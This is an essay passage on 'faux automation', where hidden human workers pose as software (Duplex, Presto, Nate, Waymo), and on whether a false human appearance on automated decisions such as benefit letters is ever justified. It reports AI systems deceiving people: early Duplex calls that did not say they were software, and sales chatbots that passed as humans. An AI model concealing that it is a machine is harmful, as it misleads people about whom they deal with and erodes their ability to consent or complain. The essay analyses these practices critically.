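The people who labelled footage were in the same position as the Alexa technicians. Those who validated transactions were in the loop if they could change the receipt. If a shopper picked up two yogurts and put one back, what she paid might depend on what a worker concluded from the footage. Amazon's Dilip Kumar told GeekWire that the need for people was falling as the algorithms became more accurate. Outsiders cannot tell how many receipts were faux automation rather than full automation without knowing what share of transactions staff checked.

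Other hidden workers handle the cases that software cannot. Expensify, an app for expense reports, used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe handwritten receipts. Its users thought machines were doing this. Social networks relied on many reviewers to interpret posts that their software could not judge in context.

A hidden person may also steer a machine that seems to run itself. When Brennan-Marquez and colleagues were writing, a four-wheeled robot called the Kiwibot delivered food on the UC Berkeley campus while workers in Colombia sent it directions every five to ten seconds. Remote control alone does not make a system faux automation, though. The Japanese firm Mira Robotics said openly that people would control its "robot butlers" for harder jobs such as folding clothes.

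In the most extreme cases, a person does the whole task and the machine is for show. The original Mechanical Turk, which gave Amazon's marketplace its name, was an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. The blood-testing company Theranos is a less clear example, because its technicians secretly ran tests that its own machines were supposed to run, but did so on standard equipment bought from competitors. Theranos was therefore hiding other machines as well as people.

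The amount of work that hidden people do is a poor guide to how much they decide, and in some well-known cases of faux automation they supply more labour than judgment. The player inside the Turk chose every move. An Expensify worker also did a whole task, but she had little more discretion than the motor-vehicle clerk because the right answer was written on the receipt. A content moderator who saw only the few posts that software could not classify had much more discretion, because she decided whether each one stayed up.

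### Google Duplex

Google Duplex, an assistant that makes phone calls, at different times hid a machine from the people who answered and hid people from the users who requested the calls. Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* that speech recognition turned the other person's words into text, a neural network trained on phone conversations helped produce a reply, and a synthesiser read it aloud. Google added "hmm"s and "uh"s, partly to cover processing time. The system sometimes delayed its reply to a complicated sentence because an instant answer sounded less natural.

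In Google's first demonstrations, Duplex did not tell the people it called that they were talking to a machine. Critics called this deceptive, and Google promised that the system would identify itself. At a later demonstration, a Popular Science reporter answered one of its calls and heard it announce that it was an automated service (*This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service*).

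A year after the launch, Google disclosed to reporters that a human started about 25% of Duplex calls and that a human intervened in about 15% of the calls that software started, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). Those interventions add about 11 percentage points (15% of the remaining 75%), so people took part in about 36% of all calls.

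The newspaper's own tests produced four successful bookings, three of them made by people. In one of those three calls, the caller ID at a Thai restaurant read "Google Assistant", and a man with an Irish accent asked for a table. When asked whether he was a robot, he laughed and said no. The waiter still thought he had spoken to a very convincing machine, but Google confirmed that the caller worked in a call centre. The newspaper concluded that humans still largely operated Duplex. Google's figures do not support this, and four bookings, two of them at the same restaurant, are too few to show that the figures are wrong.

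Google had not kept the human operators entirely secret either. The newspaper pointed out that the company's first demonstrations did not mention them, but Leviathan and Matias explained in their announcement that the software completed most tasks alone and passed those it could not complete, such as unusually complex appointments, to a human operator. Experienced operators also monitored calls while the system learned a new kind of task, and could change what it did during the call.

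Brennan-Marquez and colleagues put Duplex in both mismatched cells, because a person was passing for a machine that was passing for a person. This is true of the service as a whole, but a single call usually belongs in one column of their table:

| Who makes the call | For the user who requested it | For the person who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Software that does not identify itself | Full automation | Skeuomorphic humanity |
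| Software that identifies itself | Full automation | Full automation |
| A call-centre worker, under the name "Google Assistant" | Faux automation | Faux automation, if she takes the caller for software |

A call can move from one category to another if a human takes over halfway through. The waiter's call was still faux automation for him after the caller said he was talking to a human, because he did not believe it.

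### Nate and Presto

Nate and Presto Automation, two American companies, got into legal trouble over what they told investors about their hidden workers. Presto sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Its own version, introduced in September 2022, turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India. The workers entered every order, and the system then read a confirmation to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders. These figures come from *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

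Presto had told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. It also advertised "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but these counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If a worker in Manila typed the entire order, it still counted as an order without intervention. One executive objected internally that the company was telling investors about the AI's accuracy when the AI was doing none of the work. An analyst who covered the stock had assumed any human involvement would count as an intervention.

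The SEC found that Presto had made misleading statements and ordered it not to commit further violations. It imposed no fine after considering the company's finances, cooperation and efforts to correct its disclosures. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. One of the provisions it violated requires only negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone.

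The allegations against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, are more serious. Nate's shopping app promised to use AI to complete purchases from any online store after a single tap. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the rate, told employees to keep the rate secret, and raised more than $40 million. In a parallel civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that he told one investor the rate was above 90%.

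After a news article questioned Nate's technology in 2022, Saniger allegedly told people that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" to complete purchases only in certain "edge cases", according to *The First Real Test* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The claim was plausible because many honest companies use people for exceptions. A customer or investor who sees only completed purchases cannot tell whether people handled 3% of them or all of them.

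Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first about AI disclosures to head towards trial rather than settlement. In June 2026 the court was expecting pretrial motions in September and had scheduled a status conference for 5 November.

### Advising a car or deciding for it

Waymo's driverless taxis are a harder case because the company says its remote workers only give advice. The software can send a request to a remote agent when it cannot resolve a situation. In February 2026 about 70 agents, roughly half of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. That is one agent for every 43 cars, which is too few to drive the whole fleet. But Waymo had not disclosed how often the cars needed help.

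Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that the company's remote agents give guidance and that Waymo is "always in charge of the dynamic driving task", as quoted in SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). The company says their input is advice that the software can use or reject. A team in the United States that responds to crashes and safety incidents has more direct control and can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

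Suppose a taxi stops behind a delivery lorry, and the taxi's software sends an agent the camera images with the question of whether the lorry is parked. The taxi goes round the lorry if she answers yes and waits if she answers no. Her answer changes what the taxi does, so this is a real query in the sense of Chiodo and colleagues. Judging whether a lorry is about to move also takes more discretion than reading a receipt.

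The software can reject her answer, which gives it something like formal authority. But it sent the request because it could not determine whether the lorry was parked. On this question, it is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, and the agent has real authority.

The software may still be able to judge whether it is safe to pull out. If the agent answers that the lorry is parked but the sensors detect a cyclist alongside, the taxi should stay put. The agent then decides what to do about the lorry, and the software decides whether each movement is safe. Waymo's claim to be in charge of the driving could be true even with the agent as a human in the loop.

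This division depends on the software rejecting dangerous advice. All seven autonomous vehicle companies that Senator Ed Markey investigated claimed that their systems would do so. His office says a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. If the software follows bad advice as readily as good, it resembles the benefits official who can overrule a model but never does. Waymo could test for this by including some dangerous advice in a simulation.

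A passenger who believes that the taxi never needs human help experiences faux automation whenever an agent decides what it does. People can also make the opposite mistake: someone who discovers that a system has hidden helpers may conclude too quickly that they do everything. In *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, Sims originally described the cars as switching control to remote drivers. A correction now says that the agents provide information while the software remains in control, but the headline still suggests otherwise. The article also repeats the claim that Just Walk Out relied on workers in India to monitor customers.

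### Why companies hide people, and whom it harms

People behind a machine fill the gaps until full automation is possible. They also let a company learn how customers will use a product before it is finished, and their work can provide examples for training the software. The New York Times suggested that Google might be using its human callers in this way. Presto eventually announced a version that needed no humans in the loop, but did not respond when Restaurant Dive asked how it had improved the technology. Reaching full automation can take a long time. Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, expects people to have a role in how the cars behave for the foreseeable future, according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*.

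People can also be cheaper than technology. Kiwibot's operators earned less than $2 an hour, and their directions saved the company from buying sophisticated sensors. Because their wages were so low, the company had less reason to finish the automation.

These motives explain why a company uses people, but not why it hides them, since Mira Robotics used them openly. The wish to attract investment explains the hiding better. If every order needs a worker, costs rise with sales, so investors will probably pay more for a company whose software seems to work alone. Presto received about $50 million when it went public in 2022, while presenting itself as a technology company with great potential for growth.

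When the claim is false, people other than investors also lose. Prosecutors in the Nate case argue that such deception takes money from legitimate start-ups and makes investors sceptical of real breakthroughs. The public may become sceptical too. The report by Senator Markey's office argues that because Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" needs constant human supervision, people may reasonably doubt whether the company's robotaxis really drive themselves.

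Customers may reveal things to a machine that they would not tell a person. Expensify's users were dismayed that strangers had read their receipts, which often contain sensitive information. Amazon marketed an Alexa alarm clock for the bedroom, where an owner might accept a computer listening but not a technician. A technician who hears a private conversation intrudes even without any say in Alexa's answer, but the table classifies the request as full automation and does not record this harm.

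Concealment also makes it easier to ignore how companies treat the workers. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite a study estimating that workers on Mechanical Turk earned about $2 an hour on average and that 96% earned less than the US federal minimum wage. Content moderators had to look at gruesome images, often with inadequate support. Customers who think that software does the work have no reason to ask about workers' pay or what they have to look at, although concealment did not cause these problems.

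All these harms can occur even if the hidden person decides nothing. If she does decide, people may also misdirect their complaints, as when social network users blame an algorithm for a moderator's decision.

### Whether hiding the human can be ideal

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues consider whether a system could ever work best when a human decides but a machine appears to. They admit they find such cases hard to imagine, but offer two rough analogies. In a firing squad, nobody can tell which member fired the fatal shot, and traditionally one rifle holds a blank so that each member can deny responsibility. An unsigned, or *per curiam*, court opinion is issued by the court as a whole and names no judge as its author.

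Neither example really belongs in the cell. Everyone at an execution knows that people are firing the rifles, and everyone who reads an unsigned opinion knows that judges decided the case. These practices hide only which person was responsible. Under the definitions used here, the unsigned opinion counts as manifest humanity even though its author is unnamed. The firing squad fits the table even less well, because it carries out a court's decision that the prisoner will die.

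As the examples show, an organisation can have good reasons to hide someone's identity, but it can usually do so without pretending to be automated. A social network that fears for its moderators' safety can tell a user that a person removed her post without naming the person. She then knows that someone exercised judgment and that the company is answerable for that person's work. Blaming an algorithm would mislead her without protecting the moderator any better.

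The article also describes a better candidate, the "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a researcher secretly controls a system that the participant believes is autonomous. This lets the researcher study how people would use a machine that isn't finished. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues treat the method as a step towards full automation, but during the experiment it is true faux automation, and the researcher needs the false appearance because participants might behave differently if they knew a person was in control. The deception is easiest to justify when little is at stake for the participants and they learn the truth afterwards, and a company that sells a product this way usually offers neither safeguard.

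A clinic might also have a reason to hide a human's involvement. Suppose a patient will admit to a drinking problem if she thinks only a program will read her answers, but not if she knows a nurse will. If a nurse secretly reads them and arranges treatment, the deception may do her some good. But it works only because she reveals something she did not want to tell a person, which is what Expensify's users objected to. If the clinic told her about the nurse, she might leave the question blank, and she is entitled to do so.

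## Whether the appearance of a human has value of its own

If hiding a nurse can benefit a patient, showing people a human who decides nothing might do some good too. We can test this with the signed and automated versions of the benefit letter, assuming that the model refused the claim and no official read it. If the signed letter is better for anyone, the appearance of a human has some value that does not come from a human's work.

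The argument that it is better has three premises:

- A visible human makes a decision feel fairer or easier to accept.
- It is good for people to accept decisions.
- The human needs no real power to have this effect.

A signature is a visible sign of a regular and fair procedure, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that whether people see a decision as legitimate, especially one that goes against them, often depends on such signs. This lends some support to the idea that the appearance of a human has value of its own.

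### How people react to a human label

Most of the evidence on the first premise comes from experiments in which people read about a decision and rate it. In an online experiment about nursing care plans in Japan, Naomi Aoki found that assuring people that humans are still in the loop matters for public trust in AI. The study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, according to the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* reports an experiment with 572 people that compared decisions by EU politicians, by AI alone and by both together. Participants tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. They rated politicians with AI the same as politicians alone on how decisions are made and what the decisions achieve, but thought the existing arrangements gave citizens more opportunity to take part.

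Adding a human does not always help this much. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed identical medical advice to 2,280 people across two studies and changed only its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to an AI than when it was attributed to a physician. They also rated it lower when it was attributed to a physician working with an AI, so the physician's involvement did not remove their objection to the AI.

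Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people thought a loan procedure was or how fairly informed they felt. They gave each of 267 people a description of a fictional loan process, for either a home or a holiday, with or without an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel more fairly informed. A more exploratory analysis suggested that human oversight may even have made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias.

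Other features of a decision can matter more than who makes it. When American adults considered hypothetical medical visits that used AI, a clinician's presence increased their trust, but the AI's accuracy outweighed every other feature, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*. In an experiment with 1,502 Americans, described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, people trusted human nurses more, but how intuitive the advice seemed mattered most. The task matters too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a 2018 experiment by Lee in which people thought algorithms were less fair for tasks such as hiring, partly because they found it dehumanising to have a machine evaluate them.

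A visible human therefore often, but not always, makes a decision more acceptable. These experiments also cannot show that a false appearance of human control is enough to do so, because participants had no reason to doubt the descriptions they read. Someone who read that a doctor checks the AI's advice was rating an arrangement in which a doctor really checks it.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review for general readers, lists several reasons people give for preferring a human, all of them beliefs about what the human can do. People think that a human can consider their circumstances, change her mind, explain the result and answer for mistakes. The review adds that even a purely symbolic human can make a decision feel more familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone. This would be a benefit of appearance alone, but the article cited for it, by Brennan-Marquez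 and colleagues (2019), contains no experiment.

### Machines that passed for people

Experiments that misled people provide better evidence on false appearances. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) describes a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to below the level of inexperienced workers.

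The software was equally competent in both cases, but customers who knew they were dealing with software were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The loss was smaller when customers were told later in the process or had previous experience with AI.

This large effect came from the appearance of a human and not from any human's power, since the caller was not human. But the gain went to the seller. Sales figures cannot show whether customers who bought something only because they thought the caller was a person were glad of it afterwards.

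Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, measured something that can benefit both sides. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to exploit the other but both do better if both cooperate. Each person played with another human or with a bot, and the researchers misinformed about half of them about which it was. The four groups match the four cells of the table in the 2019 article:

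| | Partner was human | Partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Player thought the partner was human | 170 players | 160 players |
| Player thought the partner was a bot | 180 players | 188 players |

People who played with bots cooperated 46% of the time, compared with 41% for those who played with humans. A bot that passed for a human did better than a human whom the player knew to be one. Disclosure lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bot's advantage. Players did not overcome their prejudice against bots even after many rounds with a cooperative partner.

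Players who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more, so the deception probably left many of the deceived players better off. This makes the experiment the best experimental support for the argument. As an honest alternative, the researchers told another 190 players that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it as a human, but these players behaved almost exactly like those who had received no such advice.

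It is doubtful whether this result applies to the benefit letter. The bot adjusted its play to its partner and lowered its expectations of players who knew it was a bot, so disclosure changed the bot's behaviour by changing the players'. The benefit model decided before the claimant opened the letter, so a signature cannot make it treat her any better.

### The feeling of understanding a human

The appearance of a human decision-maker can also make people more confident that they know how a decision was made. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested this in three experiments with about 400 people each. Participants considered a task done by either an algorithm or a human professional: a judge assessing whether a defendant would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist reading scans. They rated how well they understood the process from 1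 to 7, and half of them had to explain it in detail first.

| Who decides | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Before trying to explain, people thought they understood the judge much better than the algorithm. After they tried, the gap shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. The corresponding gap shrank by more than half for recruiters and more than three-quarters for radiologists.

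Bonezzi and colleagues favour the explanation that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does the same. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants who were told that ordinary people are bad at predicting reoffending no longer overestimated their understanding of the judge more than their understanding of the algorithm. In the other, asking participants to think about how they differed from a radiologist had a similar effect. In another experiment, the illusion led people to trust human decisions more.

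A claimant who sees a signature may therefore imagine how she would have weighed her own payslips and assume the official did much the same. If nobody looked at the payslips, there was no such reasoning to understand. But she would probably also overestimate her understanding of an official who had read the whole file, so some of the trust people place in real human decisions is unearned too.

### When acceptance is worth having

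Whether it is good for people to accept a decision depends largely on how good the decision is. In-Mind gives the example of DocBot, an imaginary hospital tool that produces a correct diagnosis 90% of the time. Suppose that a doctor's signature persuades 20 more patients out of 100 to follow DocBot's advice, although no doctor has checked it. On average, 18 of them follow correct advice and two follow wrong advice. If the tool were right only half the time, the same signature would help ten patients and mislead ten. The signature persuades the same number of patients in both cases, so the good it does depends on the software's accuracy.

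Patients usually gain from accepting a correct diagnosis, but a claimant with no money for rent gains little beyond peace of mind from accepting a refusal, even a correct one. If the refusal is wrong, accepting it hurts her. The agency gains either way because it deals with fewer complaints. When an organisation argues that people find a human signature reassuring, it therefore matters who benefits from the reassurance.

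Acceptance has a wider value because a state that had to force every decision on unwilling people would work badly, and people who trust an agency may find it easier to deal with. But *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties the legitimacy of public administration to legality, reasons, participation and review. An agency can provide all of these without pretending that an official made the decision. The loan experiment suggests that people notice some of them, since explanations and a right to contest improved perceived fairness but human oversight did not.

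The appearance of a human decision-maker can also make acceptance more fragile. *Governing algorithmic decisions* reports that decision-makers lose perceived legitimacy when they make mistakes, and that humans lose more than algorithms do for the same mistakes. An agency that puts an official's name on a model's decisions might therefore attract more blame when the model is wrong, even if nobody finds out that the official had no part in the decision.

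### Being heard by someone who cannot help

Research on "voice", the chance to express one's views to a decision-maker, gives the strongest support to the premise that a human needs no real power. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had 179 students perform a task for which an experimenter set them a goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Students who spoke afterwards could no longer influence the goal, but they still thought the procedure fairer than students who had no say did. Those who spoke beforehand thought it fairest. A feeling of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

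So people can value being heard even when it makes no difference to the decision, but this does not mean that they value a pretence of being heard. The experimenter really did listen, and the students who spoke last already knew their goal. They were like a claimant who is phoned by an official and told, "The system has refused your claim and I can't change that, but I'd like to hear what you think." The claimant knows that the decision is fully automated and she still speaks to a person, so nothing about the call depends on a false belief. If the agency instead sends her reply to an inbox that nobody reads, she only appears to be heard.

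The larger benefit of speaking beforehand also suggests that possible influence matters to people. Someone who is told that her opinion will count, and then learns that nobody meant to consider it, may end up worse off than someone who was never asked. De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) use the term "pseudo voice" for inviting opinions without intending to consider them. In their survey of 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation, those who thought managers did this spoke up less, and speaking up less was associated with more conflict among colleagues. A survey cannot prove which came first, and employees deal with their managers every day, while a claimant may write to an agency once. But many people deal with the same agency for years, so what they discover about one letter could affect how they read later ones.

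### Justice that people can see

Courts seem to offer the clearest precedent for valuing appearances in themselves. The saying that justice must be seen to be done comes from *R v Sussex Justices*, an English case of the 1920s. Magistrates had convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after a collision. Their clerk, who retired with them while they considered the verdict, belonged to the law firm representing the other party in a claim for damages. The magistrates swore they had not consulted him, and nobody showed otherwise, but the High Court quashed the conviction. Lord Hewart, the chief justice, wrote that justice should not only be done but "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

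Brennan-Marquez and colleagues rely on a more recent American case, *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). Before a coal company appealed a $50 million verdict against it, its chief executive spent $3 million to help elect a new judge to West Virginia's highest court. The judge refused to step aside and joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the judge should have stepped aside.

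The Supreme Court's constitutional test was whether there was a serious risk of actual bias, so the case was not simply about appearance, even though the Court did not find that the judge was biased. Courts can rarely establish what a judge is thinking, and the spending was evidence of possible bias. The passage on public perception that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote is from the Court's discussion of professional codes of conduct, which are stricter than the Constitution and come closer to protecting appearance for its own sake.

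Even so, the rule requires judges to be impartial as well as appear so, and a biased judge who seems fair must still step aside. The remedy also changes who decides. Neither court suggested that the clerk should have used a different door or that the executive should have hidden his spending, although either would have improved appearances.

The law also depends on how things would look to a reasonable person who knows the relevant facts. In the case of the benefit letter, that person would know that the model made the decision and that nobody read the file. The signature would not make the procedure look better to them, and would probably make it look worse, because the agency has added a false claim to an automated refusal.

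The analogy does support an official who has actually considered a claim and wants the claimant to be able to see that. If her letter looks like every automated letter, the claimant has no reason to believe that anyone read the file. A sentence about the payslip she checked would provide one. To give this kind of assurance, courts sometimes remove a judge who would have been perfectly fair. An accurate appearance of human review can therefore be worth some sacrifice, but the analogy does not justify creating a false one.

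### Bad news, care robots and gradual change

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think the appearance of a human can sometimes be worth keeping when a machine decides. One of their examples is bad medical news. In 2019 an American family was upset after a human doctor told a patient, by video on a robot's screen, that he did not have long to live. A relative told reporters that such news "should be done by a human being and not a machine". The family objected to the way the news arrived, and presumably would have objected just as much however good the doctor was.

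Who delivers a decision can matter separately from who makes it. Suppose software predicts that a patient has three weeks to live, and a nurse sits beside him and tells him. She cannot change the prediction, but she can stay, answer questions and fetch his daughter. She can do all this without pretending that she made the prediction. The patient needs a real person with him, and he can know exactly how limited her role is.

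Care robots are a better test because there may be no person in the room. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues suggest that ill and elderly people might benefit psychologically from care that feels human, even if a machine could do some of the work. They think this could justify keeping a human appearance permanently. In their terms, skeuomorphic humanity is already the ideal in this case.

Whether it belongs in that cell depends on what the patient believes. A man who enjoys a robot's warm voice and knows that it is a robot, like someone who laughs at Alexa's jokes, benefits from the design without being mistaken about it. His care is full automation with a pleasant design. A woman with dementia who thinks the robot is her nurse is mistaken, but telling her the truth might distress her, and she might forget it within the hour. This is probably the strongest case for a false appearance, but it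 depends on her condition and on the comfort being for her. It doesn't carry over to a benefits claimant who can understand a sentence about automation.

The appearance of a human might also help people get used to a new system. The 2019 article tells a possibly apocryphal story about an American cake mix that sold poorly when bakers only had to add water. Sales supposedly improved after the company removed the dried egg so that bakers could add fresh ones. A less successful example is an 1899 car design with a large wooden horse's head on the front, meant to keep horses on the road calm. Screens still have "buttons" long after people stopped needing them to know where to press.

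The baker in this story knows what is in the box and what she added, and nobody thinks that a button on a screen is made of plastic. These features make an unfamiliar thing easier to use without misleading anyone about who decides. The horse's head was the only feature meant to deceive, and it apparently failed to do so.

A false signature would be a poor way to prepare people for automated decisions. In the sales experiment, customers with earlier experience of AI reacted less badly to a disclosed chatbot, but people can get used to automation in this way only if they know when they are dealing with it. If an agency signs automated letters with officials' names for five years and then stops, claimants will be as unprepared as they were at the start, and many will also feel cheated.

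### Whether the practice survives disclosure

The most obvious objection to a false human appearance is that it deceives people, who generally have a right to know whom or what they are dealing with. Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of technology, told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hopes for a default right to know, at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Refusing someone a benefit would easily meet that condition. A chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours might not, and mistaking it for a person would hardly matter. Mittelstadt also calls for more research on interactions with bots, both when they disclose that they are bots and when they do not.

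Deception also makes manipulation easier. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues warn that systems that seem human can easily win people's trust and may lead them to reveal more. The features that make a care robot comforting would also help it sell a more expensive care plan. A patient cannot tell from the robot's voice whether its designer wants to help or exploit her, because the same voice can be used for both.

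Some deceptions are acceptable because people agree to them, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot cannot ask its partner for permission to pass as a human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. They argue that the people who deal with such machines must decide whether to allow this, and suggest that a society might agree on a general policy in advance. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, though they recognise that a disguised machine is harder to defend. In those auditions, the jury accepts that it will not know who is playing, which reduces discrimination and helps the orchestra hire better players.

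The screen differs from a false signature in two ways. Everyone in the hall can see the screen, so the jurors know what they are missing, and the information it hides, such as the player's gender, should make no difference to their decision. The claimant does not know that anything is missing, and the missing information could change what she does next.

Kant proposed a test for such cases in *Perpetual Peace* (1795): an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. A policy can pass this test even if it sometimes requires secrecy. For example, a drug trial still works when all the patients know and agree that some of them will receive a placebo, though none of them knows who.

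Suppose the benefit agency announces, "We sign some automated decisions with an official's name because claimants find it reassuring." Claimants who believe this will find later signatures less reassuring. If they think software produces half of all signed letters, a signature can reassure them only half as much as before, at a rough guess. If they think software produces all signed letters, a signature cannot reassure them about human review at all. The policy keeps its full effect only on people who have not heard of it or have forgotten it, and it is hard to see how the agency could justify the policy to them.

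The woman with dementia is different here too. She could have agreed to a comforting robot years earlier, while she was well, and her earlier approval would not take away the comfort. A family can also discuss the arrangement openly among themselves. Most people who receive official letters have no similar chance to approve or discuss how they are treated.

Public knowledge of the policy would also hurt officials who do read the files. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, 180 people played with a human they believed was a bot. Players cooperated less with partners they believed were bots, whether or not they were right. Similarly, an official who spends an hour reading a claimant's file and then phones may be hung up on, because the last friendly caller from the agency turned out to be software.

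## Whether real human authority matters when nobody can tell

Suppose Ana and Ruth apply for the same benefit at different offices. Both missed an interview and wrote to explain that they had been visiting their mothers in hospital. The rules deny the benefit to anyone who misses an interview without good reason. At Ana's office, an official reads her letter, decides that she could have phoned, and refuses her claim. At Ruth's office, a program refuses her claim for the same reason and no employee looks at it. The two women receive identical replies, which give the reason and the name of the agency but not who or what decided, and neither woman can ever find out.

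The replies are unsigned, so Ruth cannot complain that anyone lied to her. If she has lost something, it must be the involvement of a person with real authority over her claim. Experiments on how fair people find decisions cannot settle whether she has lost anything, because the two women read the same words and may feel the same about them.

A plan in Nevada comes close to this. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes a tool that reads hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit cases and recommends a ruling. A human referee signs the ruling if she agrees with it. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. One referee might spend those five minutes looking for mistakes while another signed without checking, and their claimants would receive the same document.

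People can be wronged without noticing, so Ruth may have lost something even though she will never notice a difference. Suppose that two juries each convict a guilty man, one by weighing the evidence and the other by secretly tossing a coin. The second jury wronged the man it convicted, even though the verdict was right and he will never hear about the coin. So the way people reach a decision can matter even when nobody can tell. It doesn't follow that a human has to decide, because the trouble with the coin is that it was just as likely to convict an innocent man, whereas a good program would respond to the evidence.

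How much Ruth has lost depends on what would have happened if she had sent different evidence. In a weak version of the thought experiment, the two offices happen to refuse the same claims. Ana's official would have changed her mind if a nurse had phoned, but Ruth's program cannot take calls. Ruth then lacked a safeguard, although she never needed it, like someone who drives home safely in a car without an airbag. In a strict version, the program would have responded to any letter, document or call just as the official would. Ruth then had every safeguard that Ana had, so she has lost something only if it matters in itself that a person decides.

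### Judgment by someone who could trade places

The argument that decision-makers and decision subjects should be able to trade places comes from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants themselves. Applied to Ruth, the argument runs as follows:

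- In a democracy, people who judge others should be exposed to the same kind of judgment, so that judging is a form of self-rule.
- A program can never need a benefit or stand trial.
- The refusal of Ruth's claim was therefore not a judgment that equals make about one another.

This argument applies even to the strict version, because it concerns who decides and not how well. It does not depend on Ruth knowing anything about it. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that the argument would still be a reason to keep some decisions human if machines produced better results in every respect. The argument also requires the human to have real authority. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that people should be able to plead their case to someone who can feel what losing a benefit means, and that humans who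 merely collect data for a more authoritative machine do not meet this need.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further goals, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such goal could be restraint. An official might refuse a benefit carelessly if she could never need it herself, so the possibility of trading places with the applicant gives her a reason to take care. A program has no personal security to make it careless, so it may not need this check.

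The argument also fits juries better than benefit offices. A court can call almost any citizen to serve on a jury, but Ana's official may have a secure job and savings, and so be very unlikely ever to apply for the benefit herself. If a remote possibility of trading places is enough, she easily meets the first premise's requirement, but a stricter requirement would rule out many human officials too.

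Henderson and Brennan-Marquez believe mercy is the one end that machines cannot achieve even in principle. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. But someone with no right to mercy might still have a right to a judge who is capable of it, just as a prisoner with no right to a pardon could reasonably object if the state abolished pardons. That right would help Ruth only if the law lets officials be lenient. The motor-vehicle clerk who had to reject a digital insurance card could not have given the driver his registration, however merciful she felt.

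### A case on its own merits

Ruth might complain instead that nobody considered *her* case. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) discusses individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal. A model trained on past claims generalises from them however accurate it is, so making it more accurate would not answer Ruth's complaint.

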